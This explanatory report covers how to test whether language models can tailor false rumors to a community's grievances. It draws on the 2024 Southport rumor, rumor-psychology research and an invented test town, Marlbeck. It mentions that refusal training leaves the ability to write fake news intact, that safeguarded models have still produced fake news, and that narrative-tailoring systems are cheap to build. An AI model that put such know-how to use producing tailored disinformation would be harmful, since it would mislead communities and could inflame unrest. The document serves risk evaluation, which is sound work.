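# Measuring whether language models can tailor false rumors to a population's current grievances

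## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Developers train these programs further to answer questions and follow written instructions, after which they can write a news item or a neighborhood post in seconds. Some researchers and governments worry that people will use them to create false rumors, particularly ones that fit what a town or community already fears. The question is how to measure whether a model can do this, and whether it does so better or more cheaply than unaided people. Being able to do this can mean several different things, and a test of one provides little evidence about the others.

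### The Southport rumor

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a town in northwest England. He killed three girls. He also injured eight other children and two adults, according to *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online*, a fact check by the British charity Full Fact. Police arrested him that day, but the law restricts what anyone may publish about a suspect under 18, so they could tell the public very little.

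A false identity for the attacker appeared online within hours. ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024), an analysis by a research group that studies extremism, traces the claim to a since-deleted post on X. The user had shared a screenshot in which a man who claimed to be the parent of two children at the class called the attacker a migrant. The user added a name and claimed that the attacker was on an "MI6 watch list" and had arrived by boat the year before as an asylum seeker. (Domestic terrorism is the responsibility of MI5, not MI6, which is the foreign intelligence service.) The attacker was in fact born in Wales to Rwandan immigrants and was not a Muslim, as VOA's *How a network of falsehoods helped inflame Britain's anti-immigrant riots* (2024) reported.

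The first people to post the claim had modest followings, as AAP FactCheck's *Southport stabbing falsehoods spread on social media* also found. It then reached Channel3 Now, a website made to look like an American television channel. At 16:50 UTC, according to Logically Facts (2024), the site published an article that set the false name beside genuine police statements. Within an hour, 270 X accounts had mentioned the name and their posts had drawn nearly 3 million impressions (displays of a post on a screen), according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report on its inquiry into the episode. Police said around midday on 30 July that the name was wrong. By 3 pm, ISD had counted over 30,000 mentions on X from more than 18,000 accounts, and TikTok's search page was still suggesting the name some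 nine hours after the denial.

That evening rioters attacked the Southport mosque and fought the police. Disorder lasted more than a week across England and Northern Ireland, and more than 300 officers were injured, according to Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots*. The parliamentary committee concluded that online activity had played "a key part" in driving the violence, though some witnesses warned against blaming social media alone. How much the rumor contributed remains a matter of judgment, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

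Immigration was already a grievance before the rumor spread. In an Ipsos poll of 1,009 British adults on 5–10 July, 31% named it, unprompted, as one of the most important issues facing the country, the highest figure since January 2017 (*Public concern about the NHS rises to its highest level post-pandemic*, 2024). The rumor came to center on small-boat crossings, which had been a prominent issue in the July general election.

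Immigration was thus a live grievance, meaning a complaint or fear widely felt in a given population at the date of the test. A test needs to state both the population and the date, because grievances vary between groups and change quickly. In the July poll, 47% of Conservative supporters named immigration, against 18% of Labour supporters. Ipsos' *Immigration seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2024) reports that by 7–13 August, just after the riots, immigration had risen to 34% overall and become the top issue, while concern about crime was up 19 points to 25%. Even a model with complete information about Britain in July would have been badly out of date on concern about crime five weeks later.

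AI probably didn't invent the claim. As far as ISD could trace it, one user embellished another person's post. AI may have helped copy it. One disinformation analyst, whose view the committee cites, inferred from the article's mixture of real statements and a false name that Channel3 Now was probably using AI to collect material from news and social media. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* described some of the site's stories as "possibly AI-generated". Both are guesses based on how the output looked. AI-made pictures did circulate during the riots, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, later overruled the company for leaving up two hateful images of Muslims that were probably AI-generated. On present evidence, people produced a rumor that fitted a current grievance very closely, and did so within an afternoon.

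### Rumor, disinformation and who is behind them

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain situation. The Southport claim fit this definition until the police denied it. Research identifies uncertainty and anxiety as major reasons people spread rumors, and both were high in Southport.

Misinformation, by contrast, has to be false or misleading. The research survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to such information "regardless of intent". The committee cites a narrower definition, which covers only falsehoods that people share without meaning to mislead, but still treats disinformation as a kind of misinformation. The broad sense is easier to test with because a tester can establish that a text is false without knowing what its author intended.

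Disinformation is false or misleading content spread by someone who knows it to be so. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation from one account and an honest mistake from another. The original post was disinformation if the X user made up the name, but not if the user had picked it up elsewhere and believed it. Outsiders can rarely establish which happened. Police arrested one X user under a law against false communications, but the case ended without a charge for lack of evidence. Tests of language models mostly avoid this difficulty, because the tester who asks for the claim knows that it is false.

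An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. Some people suspected one here. The head of counter-terrorism policing said that foreign bots had "turbo-charged" the misinformation, and the committee heard that Channel3 Now's methods resembled Russian ones. The site's YouTube channel had carried videos of car races in a Russian city. VOA found no more recent link to Russia and dated the videos to 2012 and 2013, which fits a site employee's account that the outlet had changed hands years earlier. Foreign accounts may well have amplified the rumor, but the evidence that a foreign state planted it is weak.

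Channel3 Now looks much more like a content farm, an organization or network that mass-produces posts or articles for money or political ends. VOA found that the site carried many crime stories and advertisements, and that its one bylined author had a Facebook photograph showing a Canadian racing driver. VOA's evidence suggested that the motive was money. The site apologized two days after the article. Google told the committee that it had cut off the site's advertising on 31 July, but did not answer when the committee asked how much the site had earned.

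### Models that refuse and models that do not

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a false news report. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which they reward the model for declining harmful requests. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not reliably remove its ability to write harmful text. Wei and colleagues cite work in which researchers still obtained fake news from models with safeguards.

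When a released model refuses to write a rumor, the tester does not learn how well it could have written one. Some tests therefore use a helpful-only variant, a version of the same model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Developers keep such variants mainly for research and testing.

### Five claims inside one question

To say that a model "can tailor false rumors to a population's current grievances", and that this matters, is to make five claims:

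1. The model knows the grievance, meaning what this population is worried about now.
2. The model will write the false claim when someone asks.
3. The claim fits this audience better than it fits another.
4. People believe the claim, or pass it on.
5. All this exceeds what people manage without the model.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test. Even a well-documented case like Southport settles little. ISD found that the four most widely shared posts with the false name came from accounts that regularly attack Muslims and migrants. That suggests a good fit between rumor and audience, but nobody compared this audience's response with that of an audience that had other worries. The available figures are large, but they don't measure belief. The committee reports 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker between 29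 July and 9 August, but an impression counts the same whether the reader believed the post, laughed at it or scrolled past. The committee also gives the false name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom. That figure adds up the followers of every account or page where the name appeared, so it counts many people repeatedly and includes many who never saw it.

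The five claims also differ in how much the argument for harm depends on them. A model with no information about a town can still help someone who lives there and describes the grievance in the request. If one model refuses, another may not. A rumor with no special fit to its audience may spread anyway. So if the claim about knowledge, willingness or fit is false, harm is less likely but still possible. The argument is weaker still if either of the last two claims is false, because text that nobody believes or passes on has no effect, and the model makes no difference if people would have achieved the same without it.

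### Capability, propensity, efficacy and uplift

Four words keep the test results apart. Capability is what a model can do when nothing in its training or surroundings holds it back. Propensity is how often it in fact does the thing when asked or given the chance. Efficacy is the change in people's beliefs or behavior that the output causes. Uplift is the difference the model makes to what an actor achieves, compared with the same actor using other available means. For belief, the last two come down to subtraction:

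efficacy = share who believe the claim after reading the text − share who believe it in a comparable group that did not read it

uplift = efficacy of what the actor makes with the model − efficacy of what the same actor makes without it

A test of whether the model knows the grievance measures its capability, and a test of whether it agrees to write the rumor measures its propensity. Measuring fit also requires the tailoring effect, which is how much more a message affects the audience it was written for than it affects another audience. Because this is a difference between two effects, an expert's opinion that a text "sounds local" cannot establish it.

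Capability and propensity results can differ widely. Suppose the hospital in Marlbeck, an invented town of 60,000, announces that its maternity ward will close. Testers ask a helpful-only variant of a model for 100 false items about the closure. A panel of residents judges that 90 of them address residents' worries and read as if a local had written them, which indicates high capability. The released version complies with 4 of the same 100 requests, so its propensity is low.

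The testers then run an experiment in which everyone learns the truth at the end. A thousand residents read one of the texts and another thousand read a neutral notice. Afterwards, 12% of the first group and 10% of the second believe the false claim, so efficacy is 2 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce that gap. A resident without a model then spends an afternoon writing a false item, which a third group of a thousand reads. Her item also raises belief by 2 points. The model's uplift in belief is therefore zero, though using it would have saved her an afternoon of writing.

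This model would look dangerous to someone who saw only the panel's verdict and safe to someone who saw only the refusals. Other combinations are also possible. For example, a clumsy older model that never refuses has high propensity and low capability, and it might still suit a content farm that cares about volume.

Studies often stop at an earlier stage than their subject suggests. Wei and colleagues describe a line of work in which models adapt misleading stories to a reader's attributes, community or emotional state. Showing that a model can produce such text establishes a capability, but not an effect on readers. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* comes nearer to effects. It examines 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, images, audio and false statements from chatbots. The analysts judged that 46 had a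 substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, including serious unrest, and that the other 66 had little or none. These are judgments of risk about a sample that Full Fact calls a snapshot. The report shows that such material now circulates widely in Britain, which the Southport case did not show, but it does not measure the material's effect on anyone's beliefs.

Uplift is the easiest of the four to assert without evidence, because a claim of uplift has to specify who is using the model and what they would do without it. The parliamentary committee heard that someone could build an AI system to tailor narratives to particular audiences for as little as $400. We can learn little about uplift from that price without knowing what the buyer would otherwise have done. A foreign operator who has never heard of Marlbeck would have to find out about the maternity ward and learn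 how local people talk about it, and a model might save most of that work. The resident who already knows both would gain far less from the system.

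## Why rumors spread: importance, uncertainty and anxiety

After the Southport attack, people urgently wanted to know who the killer was, and the law kept the police from telling them. The best-known theory of rumor attributes rumors to those two conditions, an important subject and a lack of clear evidence about it. The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman developed the theory during the Second World War and called it the "basic law of rumor" in their 1947 book *The Psychology of Rumor*. If they were right, much of a rumor's spread depends on how important and uncertain the subject already is to its audience. A tester who ignores this may credit a language model with an effect that almost any text on the subject would have had.

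### The basic law

Allport and Postman wrote the law as a formula:

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign "~" means "varies with". In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a 1945 paper that Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, the two psychologists counted conflicting news reports and distrusted official news as sources of ambiguity, along with missing news. So a can be high even when a council publishes everything.

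Their leading example was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which affected nearly every American. The government censored news about it. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether American losses had been greater than officially reported, and 68% said yes. President Roosevelt then gave a broadcast specifically to deny the rumors. Two days later, the psychologists asked an equivalent group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech still believed losses were greater, compared with roughly 44% of those who had heard or read it. This fits the law, since a trusted account reduces ambiguity. But the students chose whether to listen, and those who already trusted the president were probably more likely to do so.

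Multiplying importance by ambiguity is a stronger claim than saying that both matter. In the example of Marlbeck, the invented town whose hospital is closing its maternity ward, we can imagine scoring importance and ambiguity from 0 to 10.

| Subject | i | a | i + a | i × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward closure, reasons unexplained | 9 | 8 | 17 | 72 |
| Ward closure, full explanation that everyone trusts | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
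| Color of the new recycling bins, undecided | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

If importance and ambiguity added up, the fully explained ward closure would produce as much rumor as the bins. If they multiply, it produces none, because nobody needs to guess. Clearing up all the ambiguity lowers the sum by 8 for either subject, but it lowers the product by 72 for the ward and 8 for the bins. To tell a product from a sum, a researcher has to test all four combinations of high and low importance and ambiguity, and check whether ambiguity makes more difference when the subject is important.

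The formula also needs scales with a true zero, which questionnaires rarely have. On a scale that starts at 0, a subject that scores 2 and 8 ties with one that scores 4 and 4, since both products are 16. Relabeling the same answers so that the scale starts at 1 changes the products to 27 and 25, which breaks the tie even though nothing about the town has changed. It seems safer to read the law as a claim that each cause strengthens the other's effect than to calculate with it.

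### How much evidence the law had

Allport and Postman adapted the law from the psychologist Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions, not from research on rumors. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote in his encyclopedia article *Rumor* that the exact relationship "has never been demonstrated", though he thought the formula named the right variables. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk*, a review of a century of rumor research, traces many of the field's assumptions to the wartime period and finds them "basically unchallenged". A central assumption is that ambiguous situations create a vacuum that rumor fills.

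There is decent evidence that importance by itself affects how much a rumor spreads. In an experiment at a girls' school, the principal abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the experimenters planted a rumor connecting the removals with some missing examinations. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, found far more transmission of the planted rumor, and far more speculation that produced new rumors, when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant. Because confusion was already widespread, this comparison tested importance only under high ambiguity. The result therefore supports an effect of i but doesn't show that i multiplies a.

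In *A study of a rumor* (1948), Festinger, Cartwright and colleagues describe a rumor about their own research. They were studying community activities in a housing project when residents began to say that the research was communist-inspired, and the program soon stalled. The researchers then collected informal reports and gave residents a questionnaire about what they had heard. One of the planned activities was a nursery school, and Shibutani reports that 62% of people with children aged one to five had heard the rumor, compared with 28% of other residents. These parents had more at stake, which fits the principle that rumors spread more when their subject matters more to people. But the parents were also more likely to know one another and to have met the nursery's organizers, so the gap may owe as much to social contact as to importance.

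Importance and ambiguity are hard to separate outside an experiment, because people ask more questions about things that matter to them and so notice more gaps in what they know. Both were very high at Pearl Harbor, so it illustrates the theory well but is a poor test of each factor's separate effect. Researchers also struggled to measure importance, which is one reason later versions of the theory dropped the word.

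### What happens to the content

The law concerns how much rumor there is. Allport and Postman's own experiments dealt with how a story changes as people repeat it. They projected a picture full of related details on a screen and described about twenty of the details to someone who could not see it. That person told a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people. They ran the procedure with more than forty groups, among them students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials, and described three kinds of change:

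- Leveling is the loss of detail. About 70% of the details disappeared within the first five or six retellings.
- Sharpening is the selection of a few details, which people then remember and report while the rest drop out.
- Assimilation is the drift of a story toward what its tellers already expect or care about. One battle scene showed an ambulance carrying boxes marked as TNT, and people often reported that it carried medical supplies.

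Allport and Postman listed five ways in which their laboratory setting differed from real life. Most groups retold the story before an audience, and people who retold it without one gave about twice as many details. Participants were told to be accurate, could not question the person who told them the story, repeated it at once, and had no personal stake in it. The psychologists expected every condition except the ban on questions to make the laboratory version more accurate than an ordinary rumor.

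Several field studies contradicted these results. Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in their planted rumor. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, which found that many reports became more accurate as they spread, because soldiers checked what they heard and stopped listening to unreliable tellers. He also cites Warren Peterson and Noel Gist, who followed public excitement over the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found that the story grew as people added details about a suspect to a central theme. The ban on questions may explain much of the disagreement. DiFonzo, in the encyclopedia article *Rumors*, cites a laboratory study in which stories stayed more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss them.

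Leveling probably matters less online than it did in 1945, since a repost copies every word. Assimilation is more relevant to tailoring. In Southport, one user added details to another person's post that brought the story closer to an existing political complaint. Shibutani observed that planted rumors are hard to control because their content changes, and what survives is whatever the target group finds plausible. An audience can thus do some of the tailoring itself. A close fit between a finished rumor and a community's worries is therefore weak evidence of the original writer's skill, and a tester needs both the first version and the one that people ended up passing on.

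### Fear, hostility and grievance

The basic law has no term for emotion, although Allport and Postman thought that people spread rumors largely to explain and relieve their feelings. They drew on Robert Knapp, who had sorted about 1,000 American rumors from 1942 by the feeling each expressed. Hostile or "wedge-driving" rumors, which turn one group against another, made up 66%. Another 25% expressed fear, 2% expressed a wish, and 7% fitted none of these classes. Knapp's rumors came largely from a newspaper column that debunked rumors and from readers of two magazines. The percentages therefore describe the rumors that people thought worth reporting, which may not match those in circulation. They also cover only 1942. Allport and Postman wrote that as victory approached, nearly all the rumors they knew of were about the war's end.

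Hostile rumors changed to suit people's current grievances. In 1942 a false rumor accused Jewish Americans of evading the draft, which gave families with sons at the front someone to blame. Allport and Postman thought it faded because so many Jews had plainly enlisted. When food ran short, a new false rumor blamed Jews for the black market.

A 1945 study by Floyd Allport and Milton Lepkin gives better evidence that grievances matter, because it compared people within one population. It examined who believed rumors of waste and special privilege in the wartime rationing program. As Shibutani summarizes the results, belief was more common among people who thought rationing was unfair or unnecessary, who had suffered from the shortages, or who had no close friends or relatives in combat zones. Belief depended on how much the shortages bothered people. The third result doesn't fit a simple reading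 of "importance", since people with less at stake in the war were more likely to believe the rumors.

Researchers have also used rumors to infer what people worry about. In 2004 Stephanie Kelley, a US Air Force captain, analyzed 966 rumors collected in Iraq to identify the fears that kept Iraqis from cooperating with American forces. If rumors reliably reveal grievances, a tester can check poll results against the rumors already circulating.

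### Three revisions of the law

The psychologist A. Chorus proposed in 1953 that the law should also allow for how critically people think. He added a term, c, for critical sense:

R ~ i × a × 1/c

Doubling the audience's critical sense (c) halves the amount of rumor. If the unexplained ward closure scores 72 when c is 1, it scores 36 when c is 2. Differences in critical sense help explain why two people with the same worry and the same information behave differently. But critical sense is another quantity with no standard measure.

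Shibutani's *Improvised News* (1966) treated a rumor as something a group builds when it needs news and cannot get it from a source it trusts, whereas Allport and Postman had treated it as a message that people distort as they pass it on. In Shibutani's account, people pool what they know, propose explanations, and drop those that seem implausible. In his article, he describes how German soldiers invading Belgium in 1914 met unexpected resistance and falsely concluded that priests were inciting civilians to murder them, partly because they interpreted events through what they had heard of French irregular fighters in 1870.

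Shibutani compared many cases and concluded that groups judge reports fairly carefully when excitement is mild, but accept whatever suits the prevailing mood in a catastrophe or a mob. If so, critical sense (c in Chorus's formula) tends to drop just when importance (i) and ambiguity (a) are high, and the three terms are not independent. A calm survey panel may then judge a text more strictly than the same people would on the evening of an attack.

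Bordia and DiFonzo (2004), in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, looked for this collective reasoning in 14 rumors from online discussion groups. They sorted each statement by what it contributed, such as a doubt, a question, a piece of information or an expression of belief. Attempts to make sense of the situation were the largest category, at 29% of statements. The researchers could observe the process directly because the discussions were public and written. However, 14 rumors cannot show what share of rumors work this way, and the coding does not show what silent readers concluded.

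The psychologist Ralph Rosnow, who reviewed the field in 1991, replaced the law's two terms with four factors:

- general uncertainty, meaning widespread doubt about what is happening or will happen;
- personal anxiety, meaning dread of a bad outcome;
- outcome-relevant involvement, meaning how far the outcome affects the person, which takes the place of "importance";
- credulity, meaning how far the person trusts the rumor.

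These factors describe people, whereas ambiguity in the original law described the evidence, so a researcher can ask about each one in a questionnaire.

In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) argue that rumors arise in unclear or dangerous situations and help people make sense of them or feel some control over the threat. A warning that a dam is about to burst lets people leave, but more often, they argue, a rumor only makes bad news easier to bear. The threat may also be to the standing of a person or group, and a rumor that belittles outsiders can then protect the group's self-image. Including threats to standing explains why wedge-driving rumors are so common, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any hostile rumor threatens or defends somebody's identity. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure the sense of threat before the rumor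 appears.

### Testing anxiety and belief

*Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973) reports the first of the well-known tests of whether anxiety helps rumors spread. Anthony used four groups of eight people and classed each group as high or low in anxiety from a questionnaire about how anxious its members generally were. She then used data on each group's social ties to pick one member, and gave that person a rumor on a relevant subject. The anxious groups passed it on more often. At the end, members rated the subjects as about equally important, so importance does not obviously explain the difference. But the study had only 32 people, so one talkative member could have changed the result.

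In 1980 Marianne Jaeger, Anthony and Rosnow planted a rumor in college classes about student misconduct and, in some classes, had an accomplice dispute it immediately. Anxious students repeated it more, and students who had heard it disputed repeated it less, which supports treating credulity as a separate factor. Rosnow, James Esposito and Leo Gibney (1988) questioned students after a murder on a university campus and again found that anxiety was associated with passing rumors on. Hearing rumors about a murder may itself make people anxious, so a survey like this cannot establish which came first.

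Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, tested whether anxiety makes people spread rumors by creating the anxiety themselves. They told 24 students that they would have to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half of them watched a classmate fail, and the other half looked over easy sample questions. The students who had seen the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment gives some reason to think that anxiety causes people to share rumors, but no reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

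The most serious challenge comes from Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*. They studied rumors during two real crises, a college student's sudden death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Earlier researchers had mostly compared anxious people with calm people, but Pezzo and Beckstead focused on which of several rumors the same person chose to pass on. Belief in a rumor had a strong effect in both crises, while the anxiety that the rumor aroused typically had no overall effect.

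That distinction matters for tests of language models because a model can change only the text of a rumor, not its audience. The older studies support the claim that anxious people share more rumors, but Pezzo and Beckstead give little support to the claim that people share the more frightening of two rumors.

They also found that belief made the most difference to whether people repeated the rumors that caused the most anxiety. This suggests that people who hear something alarming become choosier about whether it is true before they repeat it, whereas earlier theorists had expected frightened people to check less. The finding does not rule out a separate role for anxiety, because in the sniper study people who were more anxious about the situation in general differed from less anxious people in how much they passed on. Belief is not always necessary either. DiFonzo notes that after a 1934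 earthquake in India, people acted on rumors of further disaster that they did not believe.

### People who share for other reasons

In all these versions of the theory, people who pass on a rumor mostly want to understand something or to feel safer. That explanation fits hostile political rumors less well. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) cites Donald Horowitz's 2001 review of ethnic riots, which concluded that hostile rumors mobilize violence better than accurate information does. In that setting, a person who shares a rumor may be signaling a readiness to fight and inviting others to join. Because the review focuses on riots, it cannot show how many similar rumors were not followed by one.

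Petersen and colleagues measured a different motive, which they call the need for chaos. People with this motive want to destroy the existing order and start again, in the hope of gaining status. The researchers asked participants, for example, whether they sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things. They surveyed 10,921 people in the United States across eight surveys between 2018 and 2022. In five of these surveys, participants read real rumors about Democratic and Republican politicians and said whether they believed them and might share them.

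When the need for chaos rose by one standard deviation, willingness to share rumors rose by about 10 percentage points of the answer scale (less than half a step on a five-point scale), and belief in them rose by about 7. This held for rumors about either party, even among people who identified with the party under attack. People who simply favored a party endorsed rumors about their opponents but tended to reject those about their own side.

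One of the surveys also asked why people would share. Those with a higher need for chaos more often said they would share to mobilize others against groups they disliked or to amuse friends, and slightly less often because a rumor seemed true. Each difference was only 3 or 4 percentage points per standard deviation, but the last is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people share rumors to find out what is going on.

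Defenders of the older theory have some good replies. The participants were answering a survey, not living through a crisis, so the study does not show why people share rumors when a whole town is frightened and short of news. Most people also scored low on the need for chaos, and the average in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That need may itself grow out of a grievance. Petersen and colleagues found it strongest among people who felt they were personally losing their place in society, which DiFonzo and Bordia would call a threat to the self.

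It is also uncertain how well these answers predict behavior. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to earlier work in which stated intentions matched real sharing. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) still treat the question as open in *Mindset to gain*. In two experiments with 2,704 and 3,002 American adults, they described the same policy choice as either jobs saved or jobs lost. People with a high need for chaos took more risks when the choice concerned gains and fewer when it concerned losses, the reverse of the usual pattern. Wording evidently affects their choices, but the experiments did not test decisions about sharing rumors. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* reports that a separate 2023 study of conspiracy theories on social media was observational, and that its researchers described both the partisan and the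 chaos motives as more nuanced than earlier work had suggested.

If the survey results carry over to behavior, the same pair of texts could show a large tailoring effect in one sample and almost none in another, depending on who took part. Someone who will share an attack on either party is about as likely to share an untailored rumor as a tailored one, while a committed partisan may accept one and reject the other.

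### What to measure in an audience and in a text

In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) turn this research into a framework for judging how much of a threat a rumor poses. They start with the basic law's two terms and add factors including trust in official information, the rumor's novelty and emotional tone, and its position in a social network. Based on this framework and the findings on belief and motive, a tester would want to record the following.

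| Variable | In the audience | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much people expect the outcome to affect them | Whether the claim concerns that outcome |
| Uncertainty | What people feel they do not know, and whether they trust official answers | Whether reliable evidence already settles the claim |
| Anxiety | How anxious people are in general, and about this situation | How much fear the text arouses in readers |
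| Belief | Existing attitudes, and the habit of checking | How many readers believe it, apart from how many would share it |
| Motive | Party loyalty, hostility to the whole system, wish to amuse | Which group the claim attacks, if any |
| Circulation | Who talks to whom, and what people have already heard | How new the claim is, and how it changes when people retell it |

Researchers have to take the audience measures before anyone reads the text, because an alarming item can raise anxiety and make its subject seem more important. The test also needs a comparison text, which in Marlbeck is a false item about the maternity ward that nobody has tailored to the town. If residents share it as readily as the tailored one, their worry about the ward is enough to explain the spread.

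## Whether a model knows what a population is worried about now

A writer can use a false story about Marlbeck's maternity ward to exploit a local fear only if they know the fear exists. An operator who lets a model choose the subject therefore relies on what the model knows, or can find out, about the worries of a town of 60,000 people this month. To test the model's knowledge, a researcher needs a record of residents' worries that doesn't come from the model.

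### Defining "live" and "local"

For testing purposes, a concern is live and local if an independent source shows that it is widespread in the place being tested at the time of the test. The tester has to set numerical thresholds for this before starting. In Marlbeck, for example, a concern might count if at least 15% of adults name it, unprompted, in a survey that ends within two weeks of the test. The 15% is arbitrary, but fixing it in advance stops the tester from giving credit for any worry the model happens to mention.

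If Marlbeck worries about the same things as the rest of the country, a model can score well by repeating national headlines. To check for local knowledge, the tester can score the national ranking of concerns as though a model had produced it. Only a model that beats that score has shown any knowledge of the town.

### Where the answer key comes from

Surveys come closest to the definition because they ask people directly. Since 1935, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country and has sorted their free answers into categories by hand, as *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) describes. Free answers can include worries that no pollster thought of, while a fixed list limits people to the issues on it, a bias that the review *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) calls an agenda effect. But Gallup's question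 is about the country, so a Marlbeck resident who is upset about the ward might answer "inflation". *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* describes an alternative that turns respondents' own answers into new questions and asks later respondents how important each issue is to them personally.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle, so a town usually needs its own survey. A national poll of about 1,000 British adults, like the Ipsos poll of July 2024, would include one resident of Marlbeck on average. Afrobarometer, which surveys opinion across Africa, interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people per country, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated human answers that uses Afrobarometer data.

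Local news and forums are cheaper and appear daily, but they record what editors and frequent posters choose to discuss. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) that people who use social media to gauge opinion in African countries may mistake the views of an online minority for those of the nation. They cite an estimate that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. Forums are also a flawed answer key because an influence operation may have written some of the posts.

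Fact-checkers' archives are convenient because they give a date and usually a place for each false claim. But they don't measure how many people share the worry behind a claim, and they include only the claims that staff choose to check. Schroeder and colleagues report that in Ethiopia and Mali, pressure and difficulty reaching reliable sources can steer fact-checkers away from sensitive political claims. An archive may therefore have the fewest entries about the strongest grievances. A tester could use forums and archives to list possible concerns, then use a survey to find out how common each one is.

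### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a survey ranks five concerns in Marlbeck, and a model ranks the same five.

| Concern | Survey rank | Model rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity ward closure | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bus cuts | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Rents | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Food and energy prices | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Litter | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, summarizes the agreement. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n concerns,

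ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.30

The agreement is positive, but it is very weak evidence that the model knows what the population is worried about. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 41 of them score 0.30 or higher, so someone guessing at random would do at least this well about a third of the time. With only five concerns, luck would be an unlikely explanation only if the score were at least 0.9, which 5 of the 120 orders reach. A longer list, or the same test in many towns, would give a firmer answer.

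Even a high score would not settle whether the model knows the town's concerns. The formula penalizes a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, although someone planning a rumor mainly needs the top. It also ignores how close the concerns are. If 22% of residents named the ward and 21% named the buses, their order may be sampling error. The tester's list also included the ward closure, which the model might never have mentioned if asked only what Marlbeck was worried about. Individual errors can be more informative than the total. Here the model put a national concern first, as one would expect if it knew the country and was guessing about the town.

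### What a model remembers, and when it stops

Training cannot teach a model about concerns that arose after its training cutoff, the date on which its training text ends. Concerns can shift within weeks, as British concern about crime did around the time of the 2024 riots, so a few months' difference in the cutoff can determine the result.

The cutoff date a developer states for a model is a poor guide to how recent its knowledge is. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, so its scores first dropped almost two years before the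 declared cutoff. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the drop came nearly a year before the declared cutoff. A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff, because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, user feedback collected after the main training data can leak later information into it. The questions in *LLMLagBench* came from large American and British news outlets, so a model's knowledge of a small town's affairs may well be patchier than these scores suggest.

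A model can also have learned the current facts and still answer with the old ones. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced about 10,000 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change and found that at least 20 had learned about it. When a plain question asked for the province of an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised that figure to as much as 100%. Putting today's date in the model's background instructions worked much less well for most models that answered without step-by-step reasoning.

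An undated question can therefore make a model look ignorant when it has only defaulted to older, more heavily documented facts. The same study found that models knew less about smaller areas. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the successor of every abolished province, but even when the question mentioned the reform, they named the correct new ward only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, respectively. This is probably an easier test than asking what a ward's residents fear, because administrative boundaries are officially recorded and worries are not.

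### The model alone, with articles, and with web search

Testing a model without outside sources shows what it remembers from training. Concerns that first appeared after the model's release are a useful control, because the model can identify them only by guessing.

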